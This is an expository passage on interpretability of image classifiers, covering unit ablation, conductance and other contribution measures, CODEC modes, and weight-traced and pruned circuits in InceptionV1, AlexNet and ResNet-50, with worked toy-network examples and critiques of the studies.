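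The more strongly a class activated a group of units, the more its accuracy fell when the group was removed, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and the change in accuracy. For random groups of the same size, the correlation was close to zero. Activation therefore predicts fairly well which classes depend on a group of similar units, even though selectivity had predicted a single unit's overall importance poorly. However, the groups are large, so the experiment shows little about what any one face unit does. In one layer, more than a third of all units were selective for one of the four categories.

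Labels such as "face unit" also suggest a similarity to the brain that may not hold in detail. In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) examined 35 models and found category-selective units in every trained one. They then compared how these units and nine regions of the human brain responded to 515 photographs. The median correlation between units and brain regions was 0.56, compared with 0.71 between the same region in two different people. Some of the differences were systematic. For example, the brain's face area responds about equally to human and animal faces, but the networks' units did not.

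Dipani and Ratan Murty also removed units, but they tested how well the remaining ones predicted brain activity. The selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting it. This result is compatible with Prince and colleagues' finding that selective units matter for recognising certain classes, but it means that we can't use what neuroscientists know about the brain's face area to infer what we don't know about a network's face units.

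### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the unit respond mainly to one class? | Class selectivity index | Whether later layers use the response |
| Does the network as a whole need the unit? | Ablation, overall accuracy | Damage to a few classes |
| Which classes need the unit? | Ablation, accuracy per class | Jobs that another unit can take over |
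| Which classes need this set of units? | Group ablation | The role of each unit in the set |
| How much of the performance should each unit get credit for? | Shapley value | Whether units replace or need each other |
| Does a network have to learn selective units? | Training with a selectivity penalty | What the units do in an ordinary network |

Ablation with accuracy measured per class is therefore the right starting point for checking whether a unit whose picture shows a bed helps the network recognise bedrooms. But even a large drop in bedroom accuracy doesn't show how the unit helps. It might raise the score for bedrooms, or lower the score for hotel rooms, which would otherwise be higher. Like h₁ in the three-pixel network, it might do both, in different photographs.

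Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between showing that a part matters and showing what it does in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They add that the effect of a removal depends on how the rest of the system reacts. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. Ablation without retraining resembles the sudden silencing. If a network can no longer recognize a class after a unit is removed, it needed that unit as it stood, though it might learn to manage without it. To see whether the unit raised the bedroom score or lowered a rival's, researchers have to look at the scores themselves, one photograph at a time, which they can do without removing anything.

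## How much each unit contributes to one prediction in ResNet-50

A unit can be highly active on a photograph and still have almost no effect on the network's prediction. Later layers may barely use it for the predicted class, or it may raise that class's score at some positions in the image and lower it by as much at others. It may also raise every class score equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore calculate the unit's contribution, which is the share of one class score on one photograph that they attribute to the unit.

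Just below the class scores of ResNet-50, this takes one multiplication: unit u contributes w_cu · ā_u to class c, its weight for the class times its average activation. A unit with an average activation of 3 and a weight of 0.01 contributes 0.03, while a unit with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.2. Lower in the network no single weight connects a unit to a class, so the simplest method uses the gradient instead:

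contribution of u to c = a_u · ∂y_c/∂a_u

For a channel, one adds up the products over all positions.

In the three-pixel network, h₁ contributes 1 × 1 = +1 to A on the image (1, 1, 0), which is all of A's score. On (1, 1, 1), it contributes nothing to A and 1 × (−1) = −1 to B. Unit h₂ contributes 1 × 2 = +2 to B, so B's score is 1.

### Adding up the effect along a path

Activation times gradient fails where a score has levelled off. If y = min(1, u) and u is 2, the gradient is zero and so is the product, although y would fall from 1 to 0 without the unit. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed a measure called conductance to deal with this. Like integrated gradients on pixels, it moves in a straight line from a baseline image x̄ to the photograph x, but it adds up only the effect that passes through one unit:

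C_u = ∫₀¹ (∂y_c/∂a_u) · (da_u/dα) dα

The formula evaluates both derivatives at the image x̄ + α(x − x̄). At each small step, it multiplies the change in the unit's activation by the slope of the score at that point. For min(1, u), the slope is 1 until u reaches 1, then 0, so the products add up to a conductance of 1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues wrote conductance as a sum over all the pixels, which was so slow to compute that they tested it on only 100 photographs. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) used the chain rule to reduce this sum to the shorter formula above. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the scores on the photograph and the baseline.

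With a black baseline, conductance agrees with activation times gradient on (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). On (1, 1, ¼), where A is ½ and B is 0, the two disagree, and removing a unit gives a third set of numbers:

| | h₁ to A | h₂ to A | h₁ to B | h₂ to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 1 | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| Conductance, black baseline | ⅔ | −⅙ | −⅓ | ⅓ |
| Score with the unit minus score without it | ½ | −½ | −½ | 0 |

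Along the path from a black image to this one, h₂ first raises B to ¼. Then h₁ becomes active, brings B back to zero and raises A to ½. Conductance reflects h₁'s suppression of B, but the gradient at the end of the path does not. The values for A add up to ½ in the first two rows, as they should, and to 0 in the last.

Each unit's contribution also depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, h₁ gets all of A's score for the image (1, 1, 0). With a white baseline (1, 1, 1), the path only darkens the third pixel, so h₁ stays at 1 and contributes nothing, while h₂ falls from 1 to 0 and gets the whole +1. Both answers are correct, since A requires a bright pair and a dark third pixel. Activation × gradient assigns zero to h₂, just as gradient × input assigned zero to the dark third pixel.

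Dhamdhere and colleagues tested how well several measures of a unit's importance match the effect of removing that unit from InceptionV1. For each measure, they removed the ten highest-ranked channels in each photograph one at a time and recorded how far the score of the predicted class fell. The correlation with this fall was 0.07 for activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for activation times gradient. They consider the last figure an artefact, because removing one unit is much like taking a gradient. They are probably right, but then this test gives no reason to prefer conductance, which is slower to compute.

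Their other tests favour conductance more clearly. Removing an average of 3.7 of the roughly 5,500 channels, starting with those highest in conductance, was enough to change the prediction. They also used each measure to choose five channels for telling five classes apart, then trained a simple classifier on those channels alone. Averaged over four sets of classes, the classifier was right 69% of the time with channels chosen by conductance, 57% with activation times gradient and 47% with activation.

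A correct total for the whole layer doesn't guarantee a correct total for part of it. Shrikumar and colleagues summed the contributions of a tenth of the units in a layer of a digit classifier and compared the sum with the effect of resetting those units to their values on a black image. In the second convolutional layer, conductance was no more accurate than activation times gradient. DeepLIFT, another method that compares an image with a reference, had a 43% smaller average error, but it can give different contributions for two networks that compute the same function.

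### Which photographs to show for a unit

If activation is a poor guide to contribution, the photographs that most excite a unit may also be a poor guide to what it does for the classifier. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect comes from those photographs. They removed every channel of ResNet-50, one at a time, and calculated its impact I_u(x) on each validation image by averaging the changes in accuracy and loss. The share of the effect that comes from the most activating images is then

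Σ |I_u(x)| over those images / Σ |I_u(x)| over all images

| Most activating images | First layer | Last stage | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 images (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 images (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 10% of images | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| 50% of images | 55% | 85% | 77% |

Each of the top 100 images has about eight times the effect of an average image, but together they account for only 1.5% of the total. The measure may understate their importance somewhat because it adds up absolute values, so thousands of tiny changes in the loss can outweigh a few changed decisions. Even so, nine photographs show very little of what the unit does.

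A unit's lower activations can also have a different meaning from its high ones. Unit 136 in the last stage activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dogs. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts fitted to its whole range of activations, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + .... In the last stage of ResNet-50, predictions from these sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's descriptions.

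They then replaced the unit's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss on each image. A perfect prediction scores 1 and always predicting the average scores 0. The weighted sums scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02, so even the better descriptions miss most of what the later layers use.

Another remedy is to choose the photographs by contribution. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, do this with a quantity called relevance, which starts as the class score and travels down the network. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its sum:

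R_(i←j) = (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j

where z_j is the unit's total before the ReLU. On (1, 1, 1), B has a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so h₂ receives +2 and h₁ receives −1, as before. Concept relevance propagation blocks every channel in a layer except the chosen one and lets the rest of the relevance continue to the pixels. The resulting map belongs to one unit and one class together, whereas an ordinary saliency map belongs to one or the other.

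In VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that all respond to buttons or keys. On a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons contributed positively to the "remote control" prediction, and a channel for keyboard layouts contributed negatively. On a photograph of a laptop, these signs were almost reversed. The fourth channel was active on both photographs but contributed little to either class, and mattered mainly for typewriter keyboards. Someone who saw only the activations could easily conclude that the four channels were redundant.

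Choosing examples by relevance also made channel 361 easier to understand. The images that activated it most suggested that it detects white strokes in general, but the images in which it was most relevant to the prediction showed that the network uses it for written characters. Many ImageNet photographs of safes, whistles and mops carry faint watermarks, and the channel helps the network recognise these classes by the watermark. It also responds to a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, which are legitimate cues.

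Achtibat and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people. They trained one network to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked participants whether the border had influenced a prediction. With relevance maps and examples, participants answered correctly in 89% of the cases where it had and 73% of those where it hadn't. The figures were 75% and 53% with Grad-CAM, and 54% and 50%, about chance, with integrated gradients. The people who saw integrated gradients were the most confident. All participants knew which artefact to look for, so the study doesn't show that they would have discovered the border themselves.

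### Contributions across 50,000 photographs

A contribution holds for one photograph, as the change of sign in h₁ shows. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues looked for patterns across many photographs in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026). They calculated the contributions of ResNet-50's channels on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Their method, CODEC, measures contributions to the score of the class the network ranks first. It uses integrated gradients at the hidden layer, in ten steps, and adds up the values over positions. Melander and colleagues credit the formula to a 2019 study of the retina by Tanaka and colleagues, but the formula is the same as conductance. The calculation took about four hours for all sixteen blocks on one graphics processor.

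They found that contributions are sparser than activations at every depth, and become sparser towards the top of the network. They measured sparsity with the Hoyer index, which Colin and colleagues use to measure how closely a direction follows a single unit. The index is 0 when all values are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero.

Melander and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of channels matters to each decision. But some of the difference between activations and contributions comes from arithmetic, because multiplying a list of numbers by another quantity that varies usually makes the list more uneven. For example, if four channels all have an activation of 1, their activations have an index of 0, but with slopes of 0, 0, 0 and 1 their contributions have an index of 1. The result is still useful, because a fairly short list of channels accounts for most of a score.

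In early blocks, channels that strongly raise the score at some positions tend to strongly lower it at others. This relationship weakens in later blocks, where channels more often mainly raise the score or mainly lower it. Activations after a ReLU can't show whether a channel raises or lowers the score, because they are never negative.

### Channels that contribute together

CODEC then looks for groups of channels that tend to contribute to the same predictions. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the contributions instead of the activations, to rewrite the list of channel contributions c for each image as

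c ≈ Σ_k z_k · m_k

Each mode m_k is a list of channel weights, and the loading z_k measures how strongly the mode is present in the image. The standard dictionary has three times as many modes as the layer has channels. A threshold sets weak loadings to zero. On average, the modes account for 85% of the variation in the contributions, while an autoencoder trained on activations accounts for 84% of the variation in the activations. Contributions are therefore no harder to compress than activations.

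Before training the autoencoder, Melander and colleagues set all negative channel contributions to zero. On (1, 1, 1), this would keep the +2 of h₂ and discard the −1 of h₁. The modes can therefore show which channels support the winning class, but not which ones hold it back. They also leave out channels that help only by suppressing a rival class. The main analysis used the top score alone, but Melander and colleagues also calculated contributions to the difference between the two highest scores, which would capture such channels. They found these contributions about as sparse and as easy to decompose.

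The modes were interpreted by correlating each one's loadings with each of the 1,000 classes. Contribution modes matched classes better than single channels did. They also matched classes better than activation modes did, especially in the middle of the network. The autoencoder was never given the class labels.

The contributions do depend on the class the network predicts, though, which is usually the same as the label. Suppose two photographs produce nearly identical activations, but the network classifies one as a Siberian husky and the other as an Eskimo dog. In the last layer, the contributions are the activations multiplied by the husky weights for the first photograph and by the Eskimo dog weights for the second, so they may differ considerably even though the activations hardly do. Contribution modes would therefore match classes better even if they revealed nothing new about how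 the layer organises its features.

In the vision transformer ViT-B, by contrast, activation modes matched the classes better than contribution modes did in two of the three kinds of layer that Melander and colleagues examined. But in all three kinds, contribution modes were the better guide to which parts to remove to damage the network's performance on a particular class. How closely a mode matches a class is therefore a poor measure of how much the network uses it for that class.

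### Suppressing a class and keeping only one

The removal experiments on ResNet-50 provide stronger evidence. For each class, Melander and colleagues removed the channels with the largest weights in the best-matching mode. For the black widow spider, they combined the two best-matching modes. Removing 2% of the channels (about 20 in a layer of 1,024) greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 classes, suppressing the target class required removing fewer channels when they were chosen using contribution modes rather than activation modes. The method became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7.

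The method also worked for a broader category. Melander and colleagues added together all the modes related to dogs and removed the corresponding channels in late blocks. The network could no longer classify dogs, but other classes were largely unaffected. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports a similar advantage in a model that answers questions about pictures. Removing 256 internal features changed 38.3% of the answers when the features were chosen by estimated influence, and 8.3% when they were the most active ones.

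These tests confirm that contributions identify channels on which a class depends. A measure built from effects on the class score should do this, so the comparison with activations is somewhat uneven. Melander and colleagues also learned the modes from the validation images and, unlike Bau and colleagues, drew their test images from the same set.

In the opposite experiment, they kept only a mode's top channels and removed the rest. The network then recognised the target class and almost nothing else. But accuracy on one class is measured only on images of that class, so a network that labelled every photograph a black widow would get all the black widows right and everything else wrong. To show that the remaining channels recognise the spider, one would also need to know how often the reduced network labels other images as black widows.

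### From a mode back to the pixels

For a mode to explain the input side as well, it has to lead back to something in the photograph. Melander and colleagues multiply the two factors of the chain rule for each channel in the mode, add up the results, and multiply by the pixel value:

map_i = x_i · Σ_u (∂y_c/∂a_u) · (∂a_u/∂x_i)

The sum runs over the mode's channels and all their positions. For two modes related to the class "violin", the maps highlight shiny wood and hands, as well as similar things in photographs of other classes. A mode found through violins can therefore represent a part that several classes share.

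These maps use the gradient at the photograph alone, because averaging along a path for every pixel would take much longer, so they may not agree with the contributions that defined the mode. For h₁ and class A on (1, 1, 0), the map is (1, 1, 0), which adds up to 2, while h₁ contributes only 1, because the map ignores the 1 that h₁ subtracts from the sum of its pixels. Adebayo and colleagues found that multiplying by the pixel values can also make an object stand out when the gradient is noise. The published maps show only positive values, after smoothing and a strong increase in contrast. They are suggestions about what a mode responds to, and would need the same tests on new photographs as a picture of a unit.

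Modes also replace units as the thing to be explained, and their number and content depend partly on the autoencoder's settings. Melander and colleagues found that changing the settings changed the number of modes related to the black widow class, but the sum of those modes remained very similar. Larger dictionaries produced more class-related modes without adding much information about the classes. The set of channels that supports a class therefore seems more stable than its division into modes.

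A simpler way to look for such a set is to average the contributions over all photographs of a class. For pandas, the best mode correlated with this average at 0.6. The removal experiments compare contribution modes with activation modes but not with class averages, so it is unclear how much the autoencoder helps control a class beyond what averaging would achieve. Both methods produce a list of channels and weights, and each channel may still respond to several unrelated things.

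## Following the weights to a car detector in InceptionV1

A list of the channels that support a class, such as one of CODEC's modes, doesn't show how the network computes those channels. Olah and colleagues tried to find out by reading the weights. They started from one hidden unit, found the earlier units with the strongest connections to it, and worked out what the combination computes. They call the result a circuit, which is a set of units or directions and the weights that connect them. If one could join enough circuits end to end, they would lead from the pixels to a class score, and each step would be just a weighted sum and a ReLU.

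A circuit is also easier to test than a picture. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing a weight, and can then change the weight to check the prediction.

### Names for the units at both ends

If a weight between two channels in the middle of InceptionV1 is 0.3, activity in one channel raises activity in the other, but we can't interpret this until we know what both channels respond to. Voss and colleagues compare the problem to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which requires working out what each stored value represents and naming it. They use feature visualisations as "automatic variable names" for units.

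The weights between two convolutional layers have four indices: horizontal position in the filter, vertical position, input channel and output channel. For one input channel and one output channel, the weights form a small grid, perhaps 5 × 5. Voss and colleagues print this grid with a picture of the input unit and a picture of the output unit. If the pictures show a wheel and a car, a weight of 0.3 at the bottom left can be read as "a wheel at the bottom left raises the car unit's activation".

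These names are provisional, because a unit's most activating image can mislead. If the "wheel" unit also responds to coins, every weight that leaves it links coins to later units too, but the diagram looks the same. Longer chains are more likely to contain such an error. If each name independently has a 90% chance of being adequate, the chance that all the names in a chain of four units are adequate is only about 66%.

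### Windows above wheels

Olah and colleagues' best-known circuit ends at a car detector in mixed4c, the fifth of the nine inception modules. The detector's strongest inputs from mixed4b are units that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights from the window unit are highest at the top of the filter, and those from the wheel unit are highest at the bottom.

A filter with only two positions and made-up weights shows what this arrangement does:

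car = ReLU(window_top − window_bottom + wheel_bottom − wheel_top − 1)

An upright car has a window at the top and a wheel at the bottom, so the unit outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For an upside-down car, the sum is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 and the output is 0. A window at the top without a wheel also gives 0. The weights show that the arrangement of windows and wheels affects the activation, whereas a picture of the unit might show windows above wheels even if the arrangement made no difference. One can also use the weights to predict the response to an upside-down car and then check the prediction.

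Voss and colleagues also summarise the whole filter another way. At each position, they treat the weights from all the input channels as one direction in mixed4b and synthesise the image that most activates it. The resulting grid shows windows above wheels. This method includes every input rather than just the strongest three, but it can't represent a position that responds to several very different things.

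The circuit is harder to trace in the next layer because superposition spreads the car feature over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Reaching the score for sports cars would require tracing a combination of these units through the four remaining modules, and the published circuit stops before that.

The diagram doesn't reach the pixels either. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, point out that explaining a car unit through a wheel unit leaves the wheel unit, one layer back, to be explained. They also ask what justifies ignoring all the other connections, and how much of the car unit's behaviour survives without them. The diagram uses three of the 512 channels in mixed4b and doesn't answer these questions.

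The circuit for dogs' heads is longer, spanning four layers. Its weights again make sense by position, because a unit for a head with a neck responds to the head only on the correct side of the neck. Removing the unit for right-facing heads and necks reportedly makes the network misclassify animals that face right. This shows that the unit affects classification, but not how its activation reaches the class scores.

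### Ten units that respond to curves

The evidence is much stronger for a simpler kind of unit. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in mixed3b, each of which responds to curves at a particular angle with a radius of around 60 pixels. They chose these units partly because the layer is close enough to the pixels to trace every connection back to the image, and partly because artificial curves are easy to draw.

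Feature visualisations of these units always show curves, even with a diversity term that rewards different pictures. But a unit could respond to something else at lower activations, so the researchers didn't rely on the pictures and examined unit 379 over its whole range. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and it is active in only 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. The groups' activations were well separated. Clear curves caused the strongest activations, and curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle caused the most negative values.

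Weak activations were harder to interpret because many of the images that caused them had no obvious curve. They were also far more common than strong ones, so the researchers weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency. By this measure, an activation of 500 that occurs in 0.1% of cases counts as much as an activation of 50 that occurs in 1%. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the weighted total.

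Cammarata and colleagues attribute much of the remaining 45% to labelling errors. They multiplied the activations in the layer below by unit 379's weights and synthesised images from the results, many of which revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This argument is a little circular because the unit's weights help determine the synthetic image, so it may contain pieces of a curve even when the photograph doesn't. Also, one person assigned all the labels.

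Two other experiments avoid this problem. When the researchers rotated photographs that excite one curve unit, its activation gradually fell while the activation of the unit for the next angle rose. They also drew artificial curves and varied the angle and radius. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Angles made of two straight lines excited the units less, but the response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. The units responded to curves of many colours and brightnesses.

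Some barely visible changes in the angle or radius of the drawn curves moved the activation by several standard deviations. "Responds to curves at this angle" therefore describes the general pattern well, but it doesn't predict the exact response to every curve.

The weights show where the pattern comes from. The layer below contains simpler curve units, and the weights from one of these to a mixed3b unit with a similar angle form a 5 × 5 grid. The positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the mixed3b unit becomes active when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. The weights from simpler units for the opposite angle are negative in the same places. In later layers, the curve units connect most strongly to units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, as one would expect of curve detectors.

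In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues used what they had learned to write the weights of a small network by hand, without training. On artificial curves, its units respond much like InceptionV1's over a range of radii and angles. The hand-built network has about 50,000 weights and handles colour and texture less well than the original. A rebuilt unit is stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because if the diagram omitted an essential connection, the copy would lack it too and wouldn't respond like the original. Similar responses to artificial curves don't prove that both networks respond to photographs in the same way.

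Cammarata and colleagues expected the curve units to take a week to study, but they took months. They point out that the basic idea was clear at a glance, that later studies can reuse many of the techniques, and that one explanation covers all ten units because they differ mainly in angle. But the ten units are a tiny fraction of the 5,488 channels in the inception modules. The units also leave gaps between some angles, which the directions reported in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* partly fill.

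The inputs to these units are now better understood than those of almost any other hidden unit, but their effects have been traced only into the next layers. Seven more modules separate the curve units from the class scores, and no one can read off which class scores rise when unit 379 becomes active.

### When excitation and inhibition cancel

To connect units that are more than one layer apart, Voss and colleagues use expanded weights, which leave out the ReLUs in between. If W₁ leads from the early layer to the middle one and W₂ from the middle to the late one, the expanded weight from early unit i to late unit k is

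Σ_j W₂(k, j) · W₁(j, i)

where j runs over the middle units. This can reveal a simple pattern that the separate layers hide. Unit 208 of mixed3b gets its strongest inputs from several units that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. Its expanded weights show what these inputs do together: the unit responds to a centre without colour.

Expanded weights also let us skip the narrow 1 × 1 convolutions inside inception modules. These layers squeeze many channels into a few, so their units are often polysemantic, and the wider layers on either side are easier to interpret. Olah and colleagues did this for the grids in their circuits and acknowledge that it ignores one ReLU.

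Leaving out the ReLUs is also what hides the dependence of the boundary unit mixed3b:345 on fine texture. Let L and R be the amounts of fine texture to the left and right of a boundary. A much simplified version of the circuit is

m₁ = ReLU(L − R)

m₂ = ReLU(R − L)

boundary = m₁ + m₂

The path from L through m₁ has a weight of 1 × 1 = 1, and the path through m₂ has a weight of 1 × (−1) = −1. The expanded weight from L is therefore 0, as if texture on the left had no effect. But the effect is large in both directions:

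| Texture on the right | Boundary when L = 0 | Boundary when L = 1 | Effect of adding texture on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| R = 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Unlike the expanded weight, the gradient is correct for any one image with a boundary. It is 1 when only the left side has texture and −1 when only the right side does. Voss and colleagues suggest using gradients for particular images, finding the largest gradient any image can produce between two units, or sorting the gradients from many images into a few typical cases. All three methods reintroduce the dependence on the image that expanded weights were meant to remove.

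### Thousands of small weights

Even neighbouring layers have too many weights between them to read. Voss and colleagues usually look at the largest ones. They say they don't know how much the long tail of small weights matters, but suspect it may matter a lot for polysemantic units.

One can't tell from size alone whether it is safe to leave out a unit's small weights. Suppose a unit has 512 inputs, all with an activation of 1. Three weights are 1, and the other 509 have a size of 0.01. The three large weights contribute 3. If the small weights are all positive, together they contribute 5.09, which is more than the large ones. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically contribute about 0.2, positive or negative.

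Another option is to summarise the weights with a few factors. Two factors, one for fine texture and one for smooth surfaces, account for much of the input to the units that detect a change from one to the other. However, the factors can be polysemantic themselves. For example, a single factor for a boundary unit may combine both directions of change, which again hides the important structure.

### Cutting away the rest of the network

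Hamblin and colleagues replaced the choice of large weights with an automatic method. Their basic element is the kernel, the grid of weights that connects one channel to another. For each kernel that can affect the chosen unit f, they calculate the kernel's own output a at every position and score the kernel by the average of

|a · ∂f/∂a|

The method then keeps the kernels with the highest scores, sets the rest to zero, and compares the unit's activations before and after, without retraining. It traces a unit back to the pixels.

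For unit 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, keeping only 13 of 12,864 kernels, about 0.1%, still produced activations that correlated highly with the original ones. The thickest connections show that the unit mainly responds to a magenta dot right of centre. Its ordinary feature visualisation is misleading here, because it suggests something far more complicated.

This unit was unusually easy to prune. Among 896 AlexNet units, some kept their behaviour with 0.1% of the kernels, while others had already changed considerably when 20% remained. Keeping the largest weights worked less well than any of the gradient-based scores that Hamblin and colleagues tried. They also appear to have measured the correlations on the same 2,000 photographs they used to choose the kernels, which may have inflated the results. Correlation is also unaffected by scale. If pruning halved every activation,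 the correlation would still be 1, but later layers would receive half the signal.

The method can also test whether a polysemantic unit's separate meanings have separate causes. One unit in a version of AlexNet trained to use few connections responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues extracted one circuit using the terrier images and another using the cylinder images. Each circuit preserved the unit's responses to its own images at levels of pruning that damaged responses to the other images. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. When the researchers instead split the same images into two random halves, the resulting circuits were almost the same. This is better evidence against a hidden property common to the terriers and cylinders than the unit's pictures could provide.

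Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, returned to the car unit with another automatic search. For unit m in one layer and unit n in the next, they average

|a_m| · ∂‖a_n‖/∂a_m

over a set of photographs, where ‖a_n‖ is the overall size of channel n's activations. The program selects a fixed number of units per layer, then repeatedly replaces them with units that have stronger links to those selected in the neighbouring layers, until the choice stops changing. With 100 photographs of cars and five units per layer, it recovered Olah and colleagues' car unit, mixed4c:447, and its three inputs, mixed4b:491, 237 and 373. It also found other units for cars in mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. The three-input diagram was therefore correct about these units but left others out. The program always returns five units per layer, however, so its output doesn't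 show how many the network really uses.

Rajaram and colleagues also tested whether such circuits affect which class the network chooses. They retrained InceptionV1 on composite images that show objects from two ImageNet classes, such as a sports car and a loafer, treating each pair as one class. When they blocked the sports car circuit, the network became about equally likely to choose any of the pairs that include a loafer, so it still recognized the loafer but no longer the car. Blocking the units with the largest weights had almost no effect; even a large weight contributes nothing when its input channel is inactive.

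In the ordinary InceptionV1, the researchers replaced activations along the car circuit with those from a photograph of a banana. This changed the predictions for sports cars more than doing the same to circuits chosen by weight. These results link a group of late units to a class, but the search covers only three layers and starts many layers after the pixels.

### Circuits for a whole class

Other researchers start from the class score and work back to the image. *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks* (2025) extracts a circuit for each of AlexNet's 1,000 classes. Andrade and Konkle score every connection by its activation times the gradient, averaged over a few photographs, and remove the lowest-scoring connections first. To test a circuit, they use it to calculate its class's score and take the other 999 scores from the complete network. They then measure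 how often the network chooses that class correctly, minus how often it does so wrongly. They also adjust the circuit's bias, since pruning can shift all its outputs up or down.

Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, used a similar procedure and report much smaller circuits. Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, changed the method to prune positive and negative connections separately.

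| Work | Share of the network kept | Accuracy compared with the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| Andrade and Konkle (2025) | 45.3% on average | 90.9% of the original |
| Andrade and colleagues (2025), small circuits | 5.0% (median) | 85% of the original |
| Andrade and colleagues (2025), best circuits | 13.3% (median) | 188% of the original (median) |
| Andrade and colleagues (2026) | 6% | 2% more accurate |

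Andrade and Konkle call the 45.3% "sparsity". In Hamblin and colleagues' work, which they extend, sparsity means the share kept. Andrade and Konkle measured their result on photographs that they hadn't used to extract the circuits.

The circuit in the third row does much better than the complete network, so it no longer reproduces the network's behavior. If the complete network scores 40% on a class, 188% of that is about 75%, so the two must disagree on many photographs. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle suggest that the complete network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. The way connections are scored for pruning may also contribute. According to Andrade and Konkle, connections that lower the class score get negative values and are among the first to be removed. Removing them would raise the score on photographs of the class, even if the complete network relies on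 them to keep similar classes apart. The 2026 method treats positive and negative connections separately, which addresses this imbalance.

These circuits reach from the pixels to a class, but they are far too large to read. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so a circuit with 6% of them still has more than three million. The 2026 circuits keep about 93% of the weights in the first layer and 5.2% in the sixth, where a typical connection belongs to only three of the 1,000 circuits. These figures show where the classes' pathways separate. To explain the network's decisions, someone would still have to find out what the units along each pathway respond to.

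A circuit for one photograph can be smaller. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, automatically find groups of connected units that respond to similar things in one image. Their ResNet-50 example combines 20 such circuits. *EXP-CAM* (2025) connects a mask over the pixels to a class score through selected channels in each convolutional block. It scores the connections with gradients but ranks the channels by the overall size of their activations, and Dhamdhere and colleagues found that activation was almost unrelated to the effect of removing a channel. For vision transformers, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) extracts circuits for single images because a pathway may be active in only some photographs of a class.

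### Whether a circuit still works on the next image

A circuit may match the network on the images someone tested but differ on images that are almost the same. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for circuits with a mathematical guarantee. They join the complete network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that the two sets of class scores stay within a chosen tolerance of each other for every small change to the image.

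Circuits chosen in the usual way, by testing sample images, often failed. Only 46.5% stayed within the tolerance for all the small changes on CIFAR-10, 27.6% on traffic signs, and 9.5% on TaxiNet, another image dataset. The guaranteed circuits always passed and were only slightly larger, with about 19 filters instead of 16 on CIFAR-10. But each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second. The networks were also much smaller than the leading classifiers, which current verification programs can't handle.

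Even a perfect match doesn't single out one circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six components. The network combines the components' outputs with exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and its final output always equals x₂. One component computes x₂ directly. Two others compute x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂, and combining these also gives x₂:

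x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂

The first circuit has one component and the second has two. They share no components, yet each matches the complete network on every input.
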